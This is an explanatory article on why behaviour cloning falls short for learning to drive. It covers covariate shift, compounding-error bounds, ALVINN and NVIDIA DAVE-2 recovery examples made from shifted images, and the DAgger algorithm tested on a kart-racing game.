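# Why supervised learning on demonstrations falls short for training robot drivers

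## Teaching a machine to drive from recorded driving

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task by copying a person or system that can already do it. Researchers use them for tasks that people can demonstrate but find difficult to program by hand. Driving is a standard example, given in *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015). In the simplest version, engineers record a person driving, then train a neural network to predict the person's actions from the car's sensor data. Much the same procedure teaches a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs.

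The approach is old but still in use. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that learn the whole path from sensors to driving plan, and describes reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical score) as less dominant there than imitation. Yet a network can closely predict a human driver's steering, even on recordings held back from its training, and still drive off the road within a minute.

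### One minute on a country road

In one example, a car with a single forward camera travels at a fixed speed on a two-lane road. Ten times a second, a computer receives an image and returns a steering angle.

The *state* is everything about the car and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the car's position in its lane, its heading, how wet the road is, and a cyclist about to come out from behind a hedge. The camera image is an *observation*, the part of the state that the sensors capture, so it leaves out the cyclist while the hedge hides them. The steering angle is the *action*. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the learned rule that maps an image to a steering angle. Here the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers written $\theta$.

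The *expert* is the person or program whose driving the policy copies. For example, in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a small policy largely on the driving of an autopilot program built into the CARLA driving simulator. A *demonstration* is one recorded drive by the expert, stored as observation-action pairs.

The *horizon*, $T$, is the number of decisions in a drive. A one-minute drive at ten decisions a second has $T = 600$. Kieto's policy acts twenty times a second, so the same drive has $T = 1{,}200$.

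To say how well a policy drives, researchers also need a *cost*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give each step a cost between 0 and 1 and add up the expected costs over the drive:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi^t}\left[C_\pi(s)\right]$$

$C_\pi(s)$ is the expected cost of the policy's action in state $s$, and $d_\pi^t$ is the distribution of states at step $t$ when $\pi$ has done all the driving until then. Suppose the cost is 1 whenever a wheel is over the lane line and 0 otherwise. A policy with $J = 12$ then spends, on average, 12 of its 600 steps over the line, or 1.2 seconds of the minute. The subscript $\pi$ on $d$ matters most in the formula, because it means the cost is averaged over the states this particular policy steers into.

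### What behaviour cloning minimises

*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning applied to demonstrations, with no further contact with the expert or the road. Engineers cut the recorded drives into individual pairs and pool them. An hour at ten decisions a second yields 36,000 pairs. Training then looks for the weights that make the policy's outputs match the expert's actions as closely as possible on average, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes in essentially this form:

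$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\left(a_j, \pi_\theta(o_j)\right)$$

$M$ is the number of pairs, $o_j$ is the $j$-th recorded image, and $a_j$ is the angle the expert chose at that moment. This angle is the *label*, the answer that training treats as right. $\pi_\theta(o_j)$ is the angle the network returns for the same image. The loss function $\ell$ measures the gap between the two angles, and $\arg\min_\theta$ gives the weights that make the average loss smallest. In practice, a program starts with arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small random batch of pairs.

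For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the usual loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the expert's action. If the expert steered three degrees left and the network returns two, the loss is 1; if it returns zero, the loss is 9. When the network instead chooses from a short list ("left", "straight", "right"), the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's choice. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

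This objective does not include the total cost $J$. It has no term for lane lines or collisions, and a crash could affect the weights only through a difference between the network's angle and the expert's in a recorded image. The hope is that a small enough average loss will also make $J$ small.

### Why sorting photographs is different

Statistical learning theory usually assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the examples met in use come from the same distribution. This is called the *i.i.d.* assumption, for independent and identically distributed. Under it, a photo sorter's error rate on held-out photographs is a fair estimate of its error rate on next month's photographs. The assumption is reasonable for a photo sorter because calling a dog a cat doesn't change which photograph comes next. Bagnell writes that classical supervised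 learning "exists in a vacuum", meaning that its predictions have no effect on the world.

A driver's actions affect what the camera records next. Suppose one slightly wrong steering angle leaves the car pointing one degree to the right of the road. At 20 metres per second, it drifts sideways by about 35 centimetres every second. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so without a correction its wheels reach the line in roughly two and a half seconds. During those 24 decisions, the camera captures the road from positions and angles where the expert seldom put the car, so the policy's own error has led to inputs that its training covers badly.

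Ross and colleagues state the mismatch as two different minimisation problems. Write $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy, $\ell(s, \pi)$ for the loss of policy $\pi$ in state $s$, and $d_\pi$ for the distribution of states averaged over a whole drive by $\pi$. Behaviour cloning solves

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_E}}\left[\ell(s, \pi)\right]$$

and a good driver needs a solution to

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}\left[\ell(s, \pi)\right].$$

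In the first problem, the states come from the expert's drives and stay fixed while training adjusts the policy. In the second, every change to the policy also changes the states on which its loss is measured. No dataset recorded in advance can replace $d_\pi$, because the only way to sample from it is to let the policy drive.

The states in the training data differ from those the policy meets when it drives, and this gap between $d_{\pi_E}$ and $d_\pi$ is called *covariate shift*. Photo sorters can also suffer from covariate shift, for instance when customers buy a new kind of camera, but their own decisions don't cause it. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that feedback from decisions to later inputs makes the problem worse, because a learner often relies on inputs that predict the expert's action very well in the recordings but shift sharply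 in use. Their main example is the previous action. At ten decisions a second, a human's steering angle is nearly always close to the previous one, so a policy that receives its last angle as an input can score well in training by repeating it, but then repeats its own mistakes on the road.

A policy can therefore be tested in two ways. An *open-loop* test runs the policy on recorded states, so its outputs do not affect what comes next. A *closed-loop* test lets the policy drive, so each action shapes the following state; one such drive is a *rollout*. The behaviour cloning objective is entirely open-loop. Kieto's policy, for example, had an average steering error of about 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1, measured on held-out moments of drives that also supplied its training data. Kieto notes that this shows close prediction in the expert's states but does not by itself show that the policy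 can drive. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) questions whether training and deployment should be separate phases, since when a learner's outputs alter its inputs, the second phase may have "lost all resemblance" to the first.

### What a label leaves out

The label on a photograph is close to a complete answer. If the picture shows a dog, "dog" is right and every other available label is wrong. The label in a driving demonstration contains less information. It records that one driver, in one state, on one occasion, turned the wheel three degrees left, but not whether other steering angles would have been wrong.

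Three degrees was not necessarily the best choice. Behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally, as Santana points out, but real demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and jerk the controls. A network that copies them perfectly copies these faults too. Sometimes the label also differs slightly from what the driver did. The human drivers in Kieto's project steered with a keyboard, where a key is either down or up, so Kieto smoothed the key presses into plausible steering and throttle curves before storing them.

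The label also doesn't show how bad the other actions would have been. Suppose the expert drove straight past a lorry parked on the right. If one network outputs two degrees left, into an empty lane, and another outputs two degrees right, towards the lorry, both get a loss of 4. Bagnell notes that the real goal in driving may be to avoid crashing, and that a trainer could replace the single best action with an estimate of how hard it would be for the teacher to recover from each mistake. Ordinary recordings don't contain this estimate.

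Several actions are often acceptable in the same situation, so a single label can mislead. If half the recorded drivers pass a box in the road by steering five degrees left and the other half by steering five degrees right, the angle that minimises the average squared error is zero, which takes the car into the box. Junctions pose a similar problem because the same view can call for a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on where the driver is going. Guan and colleagues describe the common remedy for junctions, which is to give the network a route command as an extra input.

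*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) presents a public dataset of unusual driving situations built by Waymo, the robotaxi company. The training and validation recordings include the path the car took over the next five seconds, but the paper argues that distance from this path is a poor measure of driving when several paths would have been reasonable. For each validation recording, expert labellers therefore graded three different five-second paths from 0 to 10. The grades provide some of the information about alternative paths that the recorded path lacks, but a person has to judge every situation.

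The largest omission is the states the driver never entered. The objective sums only over recorded pairs, so two networks can have identical losses and behave quite differently one metre off course. A careful expert makes this worse, because someone who always stays in the middle of the lane never demonstrates how to get back to it. Rare moments that were recorded also contribute little to the loss. The brake was on in only 2.0 percent of Kieto's training examples, so a policy that never braked would have agreed with the expert about whether to brake in the other 98 percent.

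### Where else a training signal can come from

The recorded action is only one possible source of a target for the policy:

- The expert's recorded action comes with the demonstration, and exists only for states the expert entered.
- An expert can look at the states the policy reached and supply the right action afterwards, which is the idea behind DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the method of Ross and colleagues.
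- A planning program with access to a simulator's exact positions and speeds can compute an action for states that no human demonstrated.
- Geometry can yield a correction when engineers know how far the car is from a good path, and *Lao Siji* (2026), a project that retrains the driver-assistance system openpilot, builds targets this way for states its own policy reached, using the logged path and the speed of the human driver or nearby traffic.
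- The outcome of the drive can serve as a score, so that training makes the actions in successful drives more likely and those in failed drives less likely.

### Three arguments, all of them disputed

The first argument against plain behaviour cloning is that there are too many possible states to label. Bagnell considers collecting data for every road condition but rejects the idea because the set of possible images is so large. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, likewise call it impractical to gather data for every state a robot might encounter. The counterargument is that a network only needs data from enough similar states, and nobody can determine by reasoning alone how many are enough.

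Another argument is that errors compound. A small error leads to a less familiar state, where a larger error is more likely, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the number of time steps in the drive. Real driving may not always come near that worst case, because a policy that steers back towards the lane centre after each slip may never get far from the states in its training data.

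The problem with training on results instead of labels, the most tempting alternative, is that a result does not identify its cause. If a car leaves the road at decision 580 of 600, the drive gets a bad score, but the score alone does not show whether the fault lay at decision 579, at decision 550 or in the choice of speed half a minute earlier. More frequent scores and large numbers of simulated drives can ease this problem, and researchers disagree about how much expert data is still worth having when both are available.

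Bagnell concludes that "one cannot learn to drive a car simply by watching someone else do it." Kieto reports an apparent counterexample, a policy that learned from about 3.3 hours of recordings, with no later corrections from the expert, and drove for hours without a collision, including on routes held out from training. But the conditions were easy. The car was alone on simulated roads, the policy received exact lane positions from the simulator's map, and each recording began with the car slightly off centre, which put a few small recoveries into the data. Kieto also presents the long drives as the author's observation, not a controlled measurement. Spencer and colleagues had already complained that the usual tests of imitation learning were too simple to bring out the harder forms of compounding error, and the same criticism applies to an empty simulated road.

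## ALVINN and DAVE-2: recovery examples made from shifted images

Kieto got a few recoveries into the training data by starting each recording with the car off centre. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University faced the same shortage of recoveries in the late 1980s, but he made his examples from ordinary driving. His software altered the pictures to look as if the vehicle were out of place and computed the steering that would bring it back. The chip company NVIDIA used the same method on public roads in 2016. Neither system is still in use, but the geometric targets in the *Lao Siji* project follow much the same logic.

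### The 1988 version and its drawn roads

ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, steered the Navlab, a Chevrolet van that Carnegie Mellon had fitted with computers, a video camera and a laser range finder. The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* in 1988, had 1,217 input units. A camera image reduced to 30 by 32 pixels took up 960 of them, a coarse range-finder image took up 256, and the last one indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The inputs fed a middle layer of 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs. Forty-five outputs stood for steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and the van steered in the direction with the highest output. The remaining output supplied the lighter-or-darker input for the next image.

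Pomerleau trained the network without a human driver, using a program he wrote to draw 1,200 road scenes. The scenes showed the road at many positions and angles and under varied lighting. Because the program had placed the road, it could also compute the correct curve for each scene, the one that would bring the van to the road centre seven metres ahead. After 40 passes through the set, the network came within two output units of the correct curve on about 90 percent of new simulated scenes. In the van, it followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. Another group at the university had driven the same course at twice that speed with conventional image processing.

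This version had plenty of recovery examples. Many of the drawings showed the road as it would look from a badly placed van, and each came with a steering label that would bring the van back to the centre. But according to Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the drawings took about six hours of computer time to produce, and they didn't always resemble the real road. When the drawn roads curved less than the test path, the network handled sharp bends poorly. Drawing multi-lane roads convincingly would have taken a far more complicated program.

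### Learning from a person at the wheel

Pomerleau therefore switched to real images and a human teacher. While a person drove the van, each new camera image became an input and the person's current steering direction became its label. He called this training "on the fly". The new network was also smaller, with 960 inputs from a single sensor, five hidden units and 30 outputs.

The label took the form of a small hill of target values across the outputs, centred on the correct direction:

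$$x_i = e^{-d_i^2/10}$$

Here $x_i$ is the target for output unit $i$, and $d_i$ is that unit's distance from the correct direction, counted in units. If the correct direction falls halfway between two units, both get a target of 0.98, their outer neighbours get 0.80, and the next ones out get 0.54. A slightly different view of the road then needs only a slightly different output, which is easier to learn than switching one unit off and another on. The computer steered in the direction given by the centre of mass of the hill around the highest output.

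In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau identified two problems with learning from live driving. First, a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the training data contains few examples of recovery. Second, a long straight stretch near the end of training produces many nearly identical images in a row, and the network may "forget" what it had learned about bends and steer straight ahead everywhere.

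The lack of recovery examples is the plainest case of the covariate shift described in the previous section. Forgetting had more to do with how ALVINN trained, because its network adjusted its weights during the drive using only a small store of examples. Recording many hours of driving first and then training on random batches drawn from all of them largely avoids forgetting. But recording more good driving doesn't supply the missing recoveries, because the additional hours contain just as few mistakes to recover from.

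*Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, a later chapter on the system, explains why Pomerleau decided against having the driver swerve to provide examples of recovery. Someone would have to switch learning off each time the van swerved away from the centre and on again as it came back, or the network would learn to swerve off the road too. The driver would also have to swerve in many different circumstances, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

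### Shifting the picture

ALVINN's software instead made 14 altered copies of every camera image. In the version that *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks* describes, each copy showed the road as if the van were up to 1.25 metres left or right of its true position and pointed up to six degrees off its true heading.

To make a copy, the software assumed the ground was flat and used the camera's known height and angle. For each pixel in the new image, it calculated which spot on the ground the pixel would show, found that spot in the original image, and copied the value. On flat ground, this mapping is always the same for a given shift, so the software could compute it in advance, and an altered image took no longer to produce than an unaltered one.

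A shifted camera also sees some ground that the original camera missed. At first the software filled these gaps with the nearest visible patch of ground, which smeared painted lines sideways along the edge of the picture. The length of the smear and the correct steering both depended on the size of the shift, so the network learned to steer by the smear. It then drove poorly, because real images have no smears. Pomerleau's second method filled each gap from ground along the van's original direction of travel, so lane lines and road edges continued naturally.

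He measured the difference on 100 real images of a two-lane road that neither network had trained on. The network trained with the cruder filling was off by 3.5 output units on average, and the one trained with the better filling by 2.2, which is 37 percent less. Both networks trained on shifted images, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shifting itself helped. The test was also open-loop and compared the networks' output with the steering of a person driving normally, so it provides little evidence about recovery.

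### Computing the label

Each altered image needs a new label, since the driver's steering was right only for the van's true position. Pomerleau used a rule called *pure pursuit*: pick a target point some distance ahead on the path the driver was steering along, and take the circular arc that leads from the imagined position to that point. The radius $r$ of the arc is

$$r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d}, \qquad d = \cos\theta\,\left(d_p + s + l\tan\theta\right), \qquad d_p = r_p - \sqrt{r_p^2 - l^2}$$

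The lookahead distance $l$ is how far ahead the target lies. The imagined sideways shift is $s$, the imagined rotation is $\theta$, and $r_p$ is the radius of the arc the driver was actually steering. The van would miss the target by $d_p$ if it went straight ahead from its true position, and by $d$ if it went straight ahead from the imagined one. Pomerleau found that control was accurate and stable between 5 and 55 miles per hour when $l$ was the distance the van covers in two to three seconds.

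Take the car from the previous section, travelling at 20 metres per second on a straight road. With a lookahead of 2.5 seconds, $l$ is 50 metres, and since the driver was going straight, $d_p$ is zero. Suppose the software shifts the image so that the car appears one metre too far right, still parallel to the road. Then $d = 1$ and

$$r = \frac{50^2 + 1^2}{2 \times 1} \approx 1{,}250 \text{ metres,}$$

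a very gentle left turn. Now suppose the car also points one degree to the right. Over 50 metres, that single degree adds about 0.87 metres to the miss, so $d$ rises to 1.87 and the radius falls to about 670 metres. The correction has to be nearly twice as sharp. On a left-hand bend that the driver was taking at a radius of 500 metres, $d_p$ is about 2.5 metres, and a car one metre too far right needs a radius of about 360 metres.

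The car never completes these arcs, because it gets a new image a fraction of a second later and steers less sharply as it nears the centre.

The rule also produces turns roughly like those of human drivers. Pomerleau cites an experiment in which people driving at 50 kilometres per hour responded to a one-metre displacement with turns of between 511 and 1,194 metres in radius. For a lookahead of 2.3 seconds, the chapter gives a pure-pursuit radius of 594 metres, but the formula as printed gives about 511, roughly the same as the sharpest human turn.

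### Keeping old examples

The other part of the remedy was a buffer of 200 examples. Each new camera image and its 14 copies replaced 15 old examples, and the network then trained once on the whole buffer.

Pomerleau tried different rules for choosing which examples to discard. Under one, each new example replaced an old one with a similar steering direction, so examples from a long straight road replaced earlier straight-road examples and not those from bends. Under another, the software discarded the ten examples on which the network had the lowest error, plus five at random. Drivers occasionally steer wrongly for a moment, and the network can never fit the resulting examples well, so without random removal they would gradually fill the buffer.

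About 50 of these cycles were enough, and they took five minutes with a person driving at about four miles per hour. Shifting turned about 50 camera images, taken along roughly half a kilometre of road, into the whole training set of 750 examples.

### What ALVINN could do

Once trained, the network processed 25 images a second and drove the Navlab at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt access road, a paved bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway. Each drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or it came to a difficult intersection. Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), reports speeds of up to 55 miles per hour. The description of his 1993 book of the same title claims a record for the longest uninterrupted autonomous drive, 21.2 miles of highway in traffic.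 A policy that couldn't recover would have been very unlikely to last 21 miles, though a best run doesn't show how often the system failed.

The shifted copies varied the van's position on the road but not the road itself, and this limited what ALVINN could learn from them. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side, ALVINN learned quickly and drove well. When the van went back the other way, it swerved from side to side because the network had come to rely mainly on the ditch, which was now on the left. Shifting could not have prevented this, because the ditch moves together with the road in every copy.

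### DAVE-2 and its three cameras

In 2015, NVIDIA started a project to steer a car on public roads with a single network that turned camera images into steering commands. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) name ALVINN as an inspiration for the resulting system, DAVE-2. Its network had about 250,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 3,994 weights in a version of Pomerleau's ALVINN network with four hidden units (Interactive Systems Labs, *ALVINN* lecture slides).

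By late March 2016, the team had recorded about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, in sun, rain, fog and snow, by day and by night. They kept only the stretches where the driver was staying in a lane, sampled them at ten images a second, and included extra images of bends so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. The network output $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius, because this value passes smoothly through zero when the car goes straight. Training minimised the mean squared error, as in ordinary behaviour cloning.

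The data-collection car had three cameras behind the windscreen to supply the missing examples of recovery. The left and right cameras recorded real images of the road from two off-centre positions. For other shifts, and for all rotations, software altered the image from the nearest camera, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground. This distorts anything that stands above the ground, such as trees, poles and other cars. The label for each altered image was the steering that would return the car to the desired position and heading in two seconds.

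The designers also have to choose how large the shifts should be, which amounts to guessing how far the policy will stray. DAVE-2's shifts and rotations were random, with a standard deviation twice that of human drivers. The group later reported that its human drivers' position in the lane typically had a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. Doubling that gives 40 centimetres for the shifts, so about one shifted image in 80 would show the car more than a metre off centre.

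To test the network in closed loop without risking a car, the team replayed recorded video and shifted each frame to match where the network's steering would have taken the vehicle. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the program counted an intervention and put it back. A real takeover, the team assumed, would cost six seconds, which gives the score

$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{interventions} \times 6\text{ s}}{\text{elapsed time in seconds}}\right) \times 100$$

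In simulation, ten interventions in 600 seconds give an autonomy score of 90 percent. On real roads, the team measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It was about 98 percent on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. The car also drove ten miles of the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane highway, without an intervention.

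If each takeover lasts six seconds, driving autonomously 98 percent of the time still means about one takeover every five minutes. That is far better than a car that drifts out of its lane within a minute, and training used less than a hundred hours of human driving.

### A robot that drifted, and a network that cheated

The best evidence that the altered images mattered comes from a failure described four years later in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a history of DAVE-2 and its successors, later named PilotNet. The group had no computer-controlled car at first, so they tested on a small wheeled robot called a Husky, with a network trained on shifted images but not on rotated ones. The robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The team suspected that it could recover from being out of place but not from pointing the wrong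 way. After they added rotated images with matching steering labels, the robot stayed on the path. This was an informal test on one robot, but it was closed-loop, and the geometry supports the fix, because a heading error of one degree needs nearly as much correction as a displacement of a metre.

A problem similar to the smeared lines that had misled ALVINN appeared again. In mid-2019, the team's new networks kept scoring better in simulation while driving less steadily on the road. The simulator altered its images in the same way as the training software, and the distortions in an altered image show how far it has been moved from the original. A network could therefore steer back to the human driver's path by relying more on the distortions and less on the road.

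Bojarski and colleagues devised a test for this. A person drove the same stretch of the Garden State Parkway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right. A network that steers by the road should stay in the centre of the lane in simulations built from either recording. If it drifts half as far to each side as the person did, it scores 50 percent. Networks trained to reproduce human paths often scored above 50 percent. When the team instead trained networks to follow lane centres marked by human labellers, scores fell below 5 percent and the cars drove very well on real roads.

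That fix moved the system partly away from imitation, because human drivers still supplied the images but their steering was no longer the label. By 2020, the best version averaged about 500 kilometres of highway between takeovers, up from about ten for an early version. The group credits many other improvements as well as this fix, and the measure excludes places where roads split or merge.

### Junctions and other drivers

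The method works for lane keeping because software can compute the right action from any position in the lane, which is to return smoothly to the centre or to the path the driver was on. At a junction, there is no single path to return to. The 1988 ALVINN sometimes produced two widely different directions at a fork and oscillated between them. Shifting the image would not have helped, because the shifted image would still show both branches.

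In *Combining artificial neural networks and symbolic processing for autonomous robot guidance*, Pomerleau, Gowdy and Thorpe (1991) left such choices to a separate set of rules and used the networks only to stay on the road and avoid obstacles. Early versions of PilotNet could not plan a route or begin a turn, so a person took over at intersections. Later versions produced seven possible paths at once, including staying in lane, changing lanes and taking an exit, and an external navigation system chose one.

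Other road users are even harder to simulate. If a car drifts a metre to the left while a van is coming the other way, the van's driver might brake, move over or do nothing, and the right steering depends on that response. The recording shows only what the driver did when the car was in its proper place. Software can redraw the road from a metre to the left, but it would show the van where it was, somewhat distorted, and the formula would give the same gentle arc back to the centre whether the van was 20 metres away or 200. The label also contains no speed. In DAVE-2's early road tests, adaptive cruise control set the car's speed, so the network did not have to control braking.

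Later, Waymo's ChauffeurNet extended the idea by altering whole recorded paths and penalising simulated collisions, while DAgger asked an expert for the correct action instead of computing it.

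## The racing-kart experiment: how small errors add up, and the DAgger remedy

Ordinary driving lacks examples of recovering from errors, so Pomerleau and NVIDIA both created them artificially. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much harm the lack of such examples can do. A policy that rarely disagrees with the expert on the expert's own drives can still do much worse than the expert when it drives by itself. In the worst case, the total gap in performance grows with the square of the number of decisions.

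### Where the square comes from

The per-step error, $\varepsilon$, is the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in a state drawn from the expert's own drives. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the bound on the total cost $J$ is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Suppose the policy also picks an action at every step while the expert drives, but the car follows only the expert. On an average step, the policy's choice differs from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that they differ at least once in a drive of $T$ steps is at most the sum of the chances for the individual steps, which is $T\varepsilon$.

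If the policy agrees with the expert at every step of a drive, it would have driven the same way had it been in control. If they disagree at some step, the policy's own drive would diverge from the expert's there, and the training data puts no limit on what the policy does afterwards. In the worst case, every remaining step has the maximum cost of 1, which adds at most $T$. Since the probability of a disagreement is at most $T\varepsilon$, the expected extra cost is at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

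Ross and colleagues cite a problem that reaches this limit of $T^2\varepsilon$. This can happen if all of the policy's errors fall on the first decision, which is then wrong with probability $T\varepsilon$, and a wrong first decision ruins all $T$ steps of the drive.

For a less extreme case, take a one-minute drive at five decisions a second, so $T = 300$, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ at every step and a car that stays wrong after its first mistake. At step $t$, the car is still right only if all $t$ decisions so far were right, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore

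$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] = T - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon} \approx 41$$

If errors did not spread, the expected number of wrong steps would be $T\varepsilon = 0.3$. Because they do spread, a policy that agrees with the expert on 99.9 percent of recorded states is off course for an average of eight seconds in a one-minute drive. About 74 percent of drives contain no mistake, but in the rest the car is wrong for an average of 158 steps, more than half the minute. If the drive lasts two minutes, the expected number of wrong steps rises to about 149, 3.6 times as many.

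The bound for the one-minute drive is 90 wrong steps, roughly twice the true figure, because a mistake that happens at a random time leaves on average only about half the drive to spoil. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 900, which is uninformative because the drive has only 300 steps. The exact formula gives about 206 wrong steps, which is still a poor result. The bound exceeds the total number of steps whenever $\varepsilon$ is larger than $1/T$.

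Many problems stay far below the limit. If the car in the example returned to the course within five steps of each mistake, it would spend only about 1.5 steps off course. Bagnell therefore advises reading $T$ as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can do damage, which may be much shorter than the drive.

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three groups along similar lines. In the easy group, the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, so enough data drives $\varepsilon$ towards zero and behaviour cloning works well. In the middle group, some error always remains, but the expert occasionally visits every state that the policy reaches. If the policy visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, its expected number of disagreements is at most $TC\varepsilon$. With $C = 10$, this bound is 3 in the example above, compared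 with the earlier bound of 90. In the hard group, error remains and the expert never enters some of the states that the policy reaches. They argue that this is the only group in which quadratic growth is unavoidable without going back to the expert. Later theorems revise the bound further.

### Falling off Star Track

Ross and Bagnell had already tried their ideas on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game similar to *Mario Kart*, and Ross and colleagues used it again to test DAgger. They chose a course named Star Track, which floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. After a fall, the game puts the kart back in the centre of the track. They measured performance by the average number of falls per lap.

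A person drove the kart at a fixed speed and steered with an analogue joystick. The learner was a simple linear controller. Software shrank each game image to 25 by 19 pixels and took three colour values per pixel, giving 1,425 numbers. Five times a second, the controller multiplied each number by a weight and used the sum as its steering angle. The weights were fitted by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights. One lap supplied about 1,000 examples.

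Bagnell reports that the behaviour-cloned controller failed three to four times per lap on average, and that no amount of training data brought it up to DAgger's level. The expert's laps were all very similar, so extra ones added few examples of recovering from mistakes. Bagnell also rules out two other explanations. The controller had not overfitted, because its error on held-out examples was close to its error on the training examples. Its formula, a weighted sum of pixels, was not too simple for the task, since DAgger later found weights for the same formula that kept the kart on the track.

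The 2010 paper offered two remedies, both of which gradually hand control from the expert to the learner. One, *forward training*, uses a separate policy for every step of the drive. The first policy learns the first decision from the expert. It then makes that decision itself, the expert takes over, and a second policy learns the second decision from the states the first one led to. Each policy trains on the kind of state it will meet, so errors stop compounding. But a lap of Star Track would need about 1,000 policies, trained one after another.

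The other remedy was SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning). At first, the expert makes every decision. In each round, a new policy learns to copy the expert in the states reached by the current mixture of the expert and earlier policies. The new policy then joins the mixture with a small probability of making any given decision, and the expert's probability falls by the same amount. After the last round, the expert leaves the mixture.

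SMILe improved on behaviour cloning, but after 20 rounds the kart still fell about twice per lap. Ross and colleagues attribute this partly to SMILe choosing a policy at random for each decision, which means it sometimes picks a bad one. With their settings, the first policy, which only copies the expert, still makes about 11 percent of the decisions after 20 rounds, while the newest, which builds on all the earlier rounds, makes about 1.5 percent.

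### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger produces one policy instead of a mixture. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Record the expert driving, and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of those states. The car does not carry these actions out.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, and train the next policy on the whole collection.
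5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the policy that did best in validation.

If an early policy drifts towards the edge of the track, the dataset gains views from near the edge, each paired with the expert's steering for getting away from it. The next policy drifts less or somewhere else, and the following round collects the states it reaches. The old examples stay in the dataset so that later policies still learn ordinary driving, which was also the purpose of ALVINN's buffer.

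On Star Track, with one new lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. It also steered more smoothly than under SMILe. This is good evidence about the cause of the falls, because the behaviour-cloned and DAgger controllers used the same input and formula and differed only in the source of their training examples. But the experiment doesn't test the $T^2\varepsilon$ formula. A continuous steering angle almost never matches the expert's exactly, so there is no natural count of mistakes, and the researchers did not vary the length of the drive. They also measured falls on the same track that supplied the training laps.

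DAgger can optionally let the expert keep some control during data collection. At each step, the car carries out the expert's action with probability $\beta$ and the policy's action otherwise. Usually $\beta$ starts at 1 and shrinks each round. Ross and colleagues found this useful in a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program. The program always jumped over obstacles from well back, so a controller trained only on its play often got stuck against them. DAgger fixed this by collecting labels for those positions, but when the expert didn't share control, the early rounds filled up with examples of Mario stuck in one place. Halving $\beta$ each round gave more varied data and a slightly greater average distance, 3,030 against 2,980, on stages about 4,250 long.

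### What one mistake costs

DAgger comes with a guarantee of its own:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the best policy from the $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with the length of the drive. The quantity $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and drives to the end.

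The term $uT\varepsilon$ comes from comparing a series of drives. In the first, the expert makes every decision. In the next, the policy makes the first decision and the expert makes the rest, then the policy makes the first two, and so on until it makes all $T$. Each drive differs from the previous one in who makes one decision. The policy disagrees with the expert at that decision with a probability that averages $\varepsilon$ over the $T$ decisions. The expert takes over straight afterwards, so a disagreement adds at most $u$. There are $T$ such changes, so together they add at most $uT\varepsilon$.

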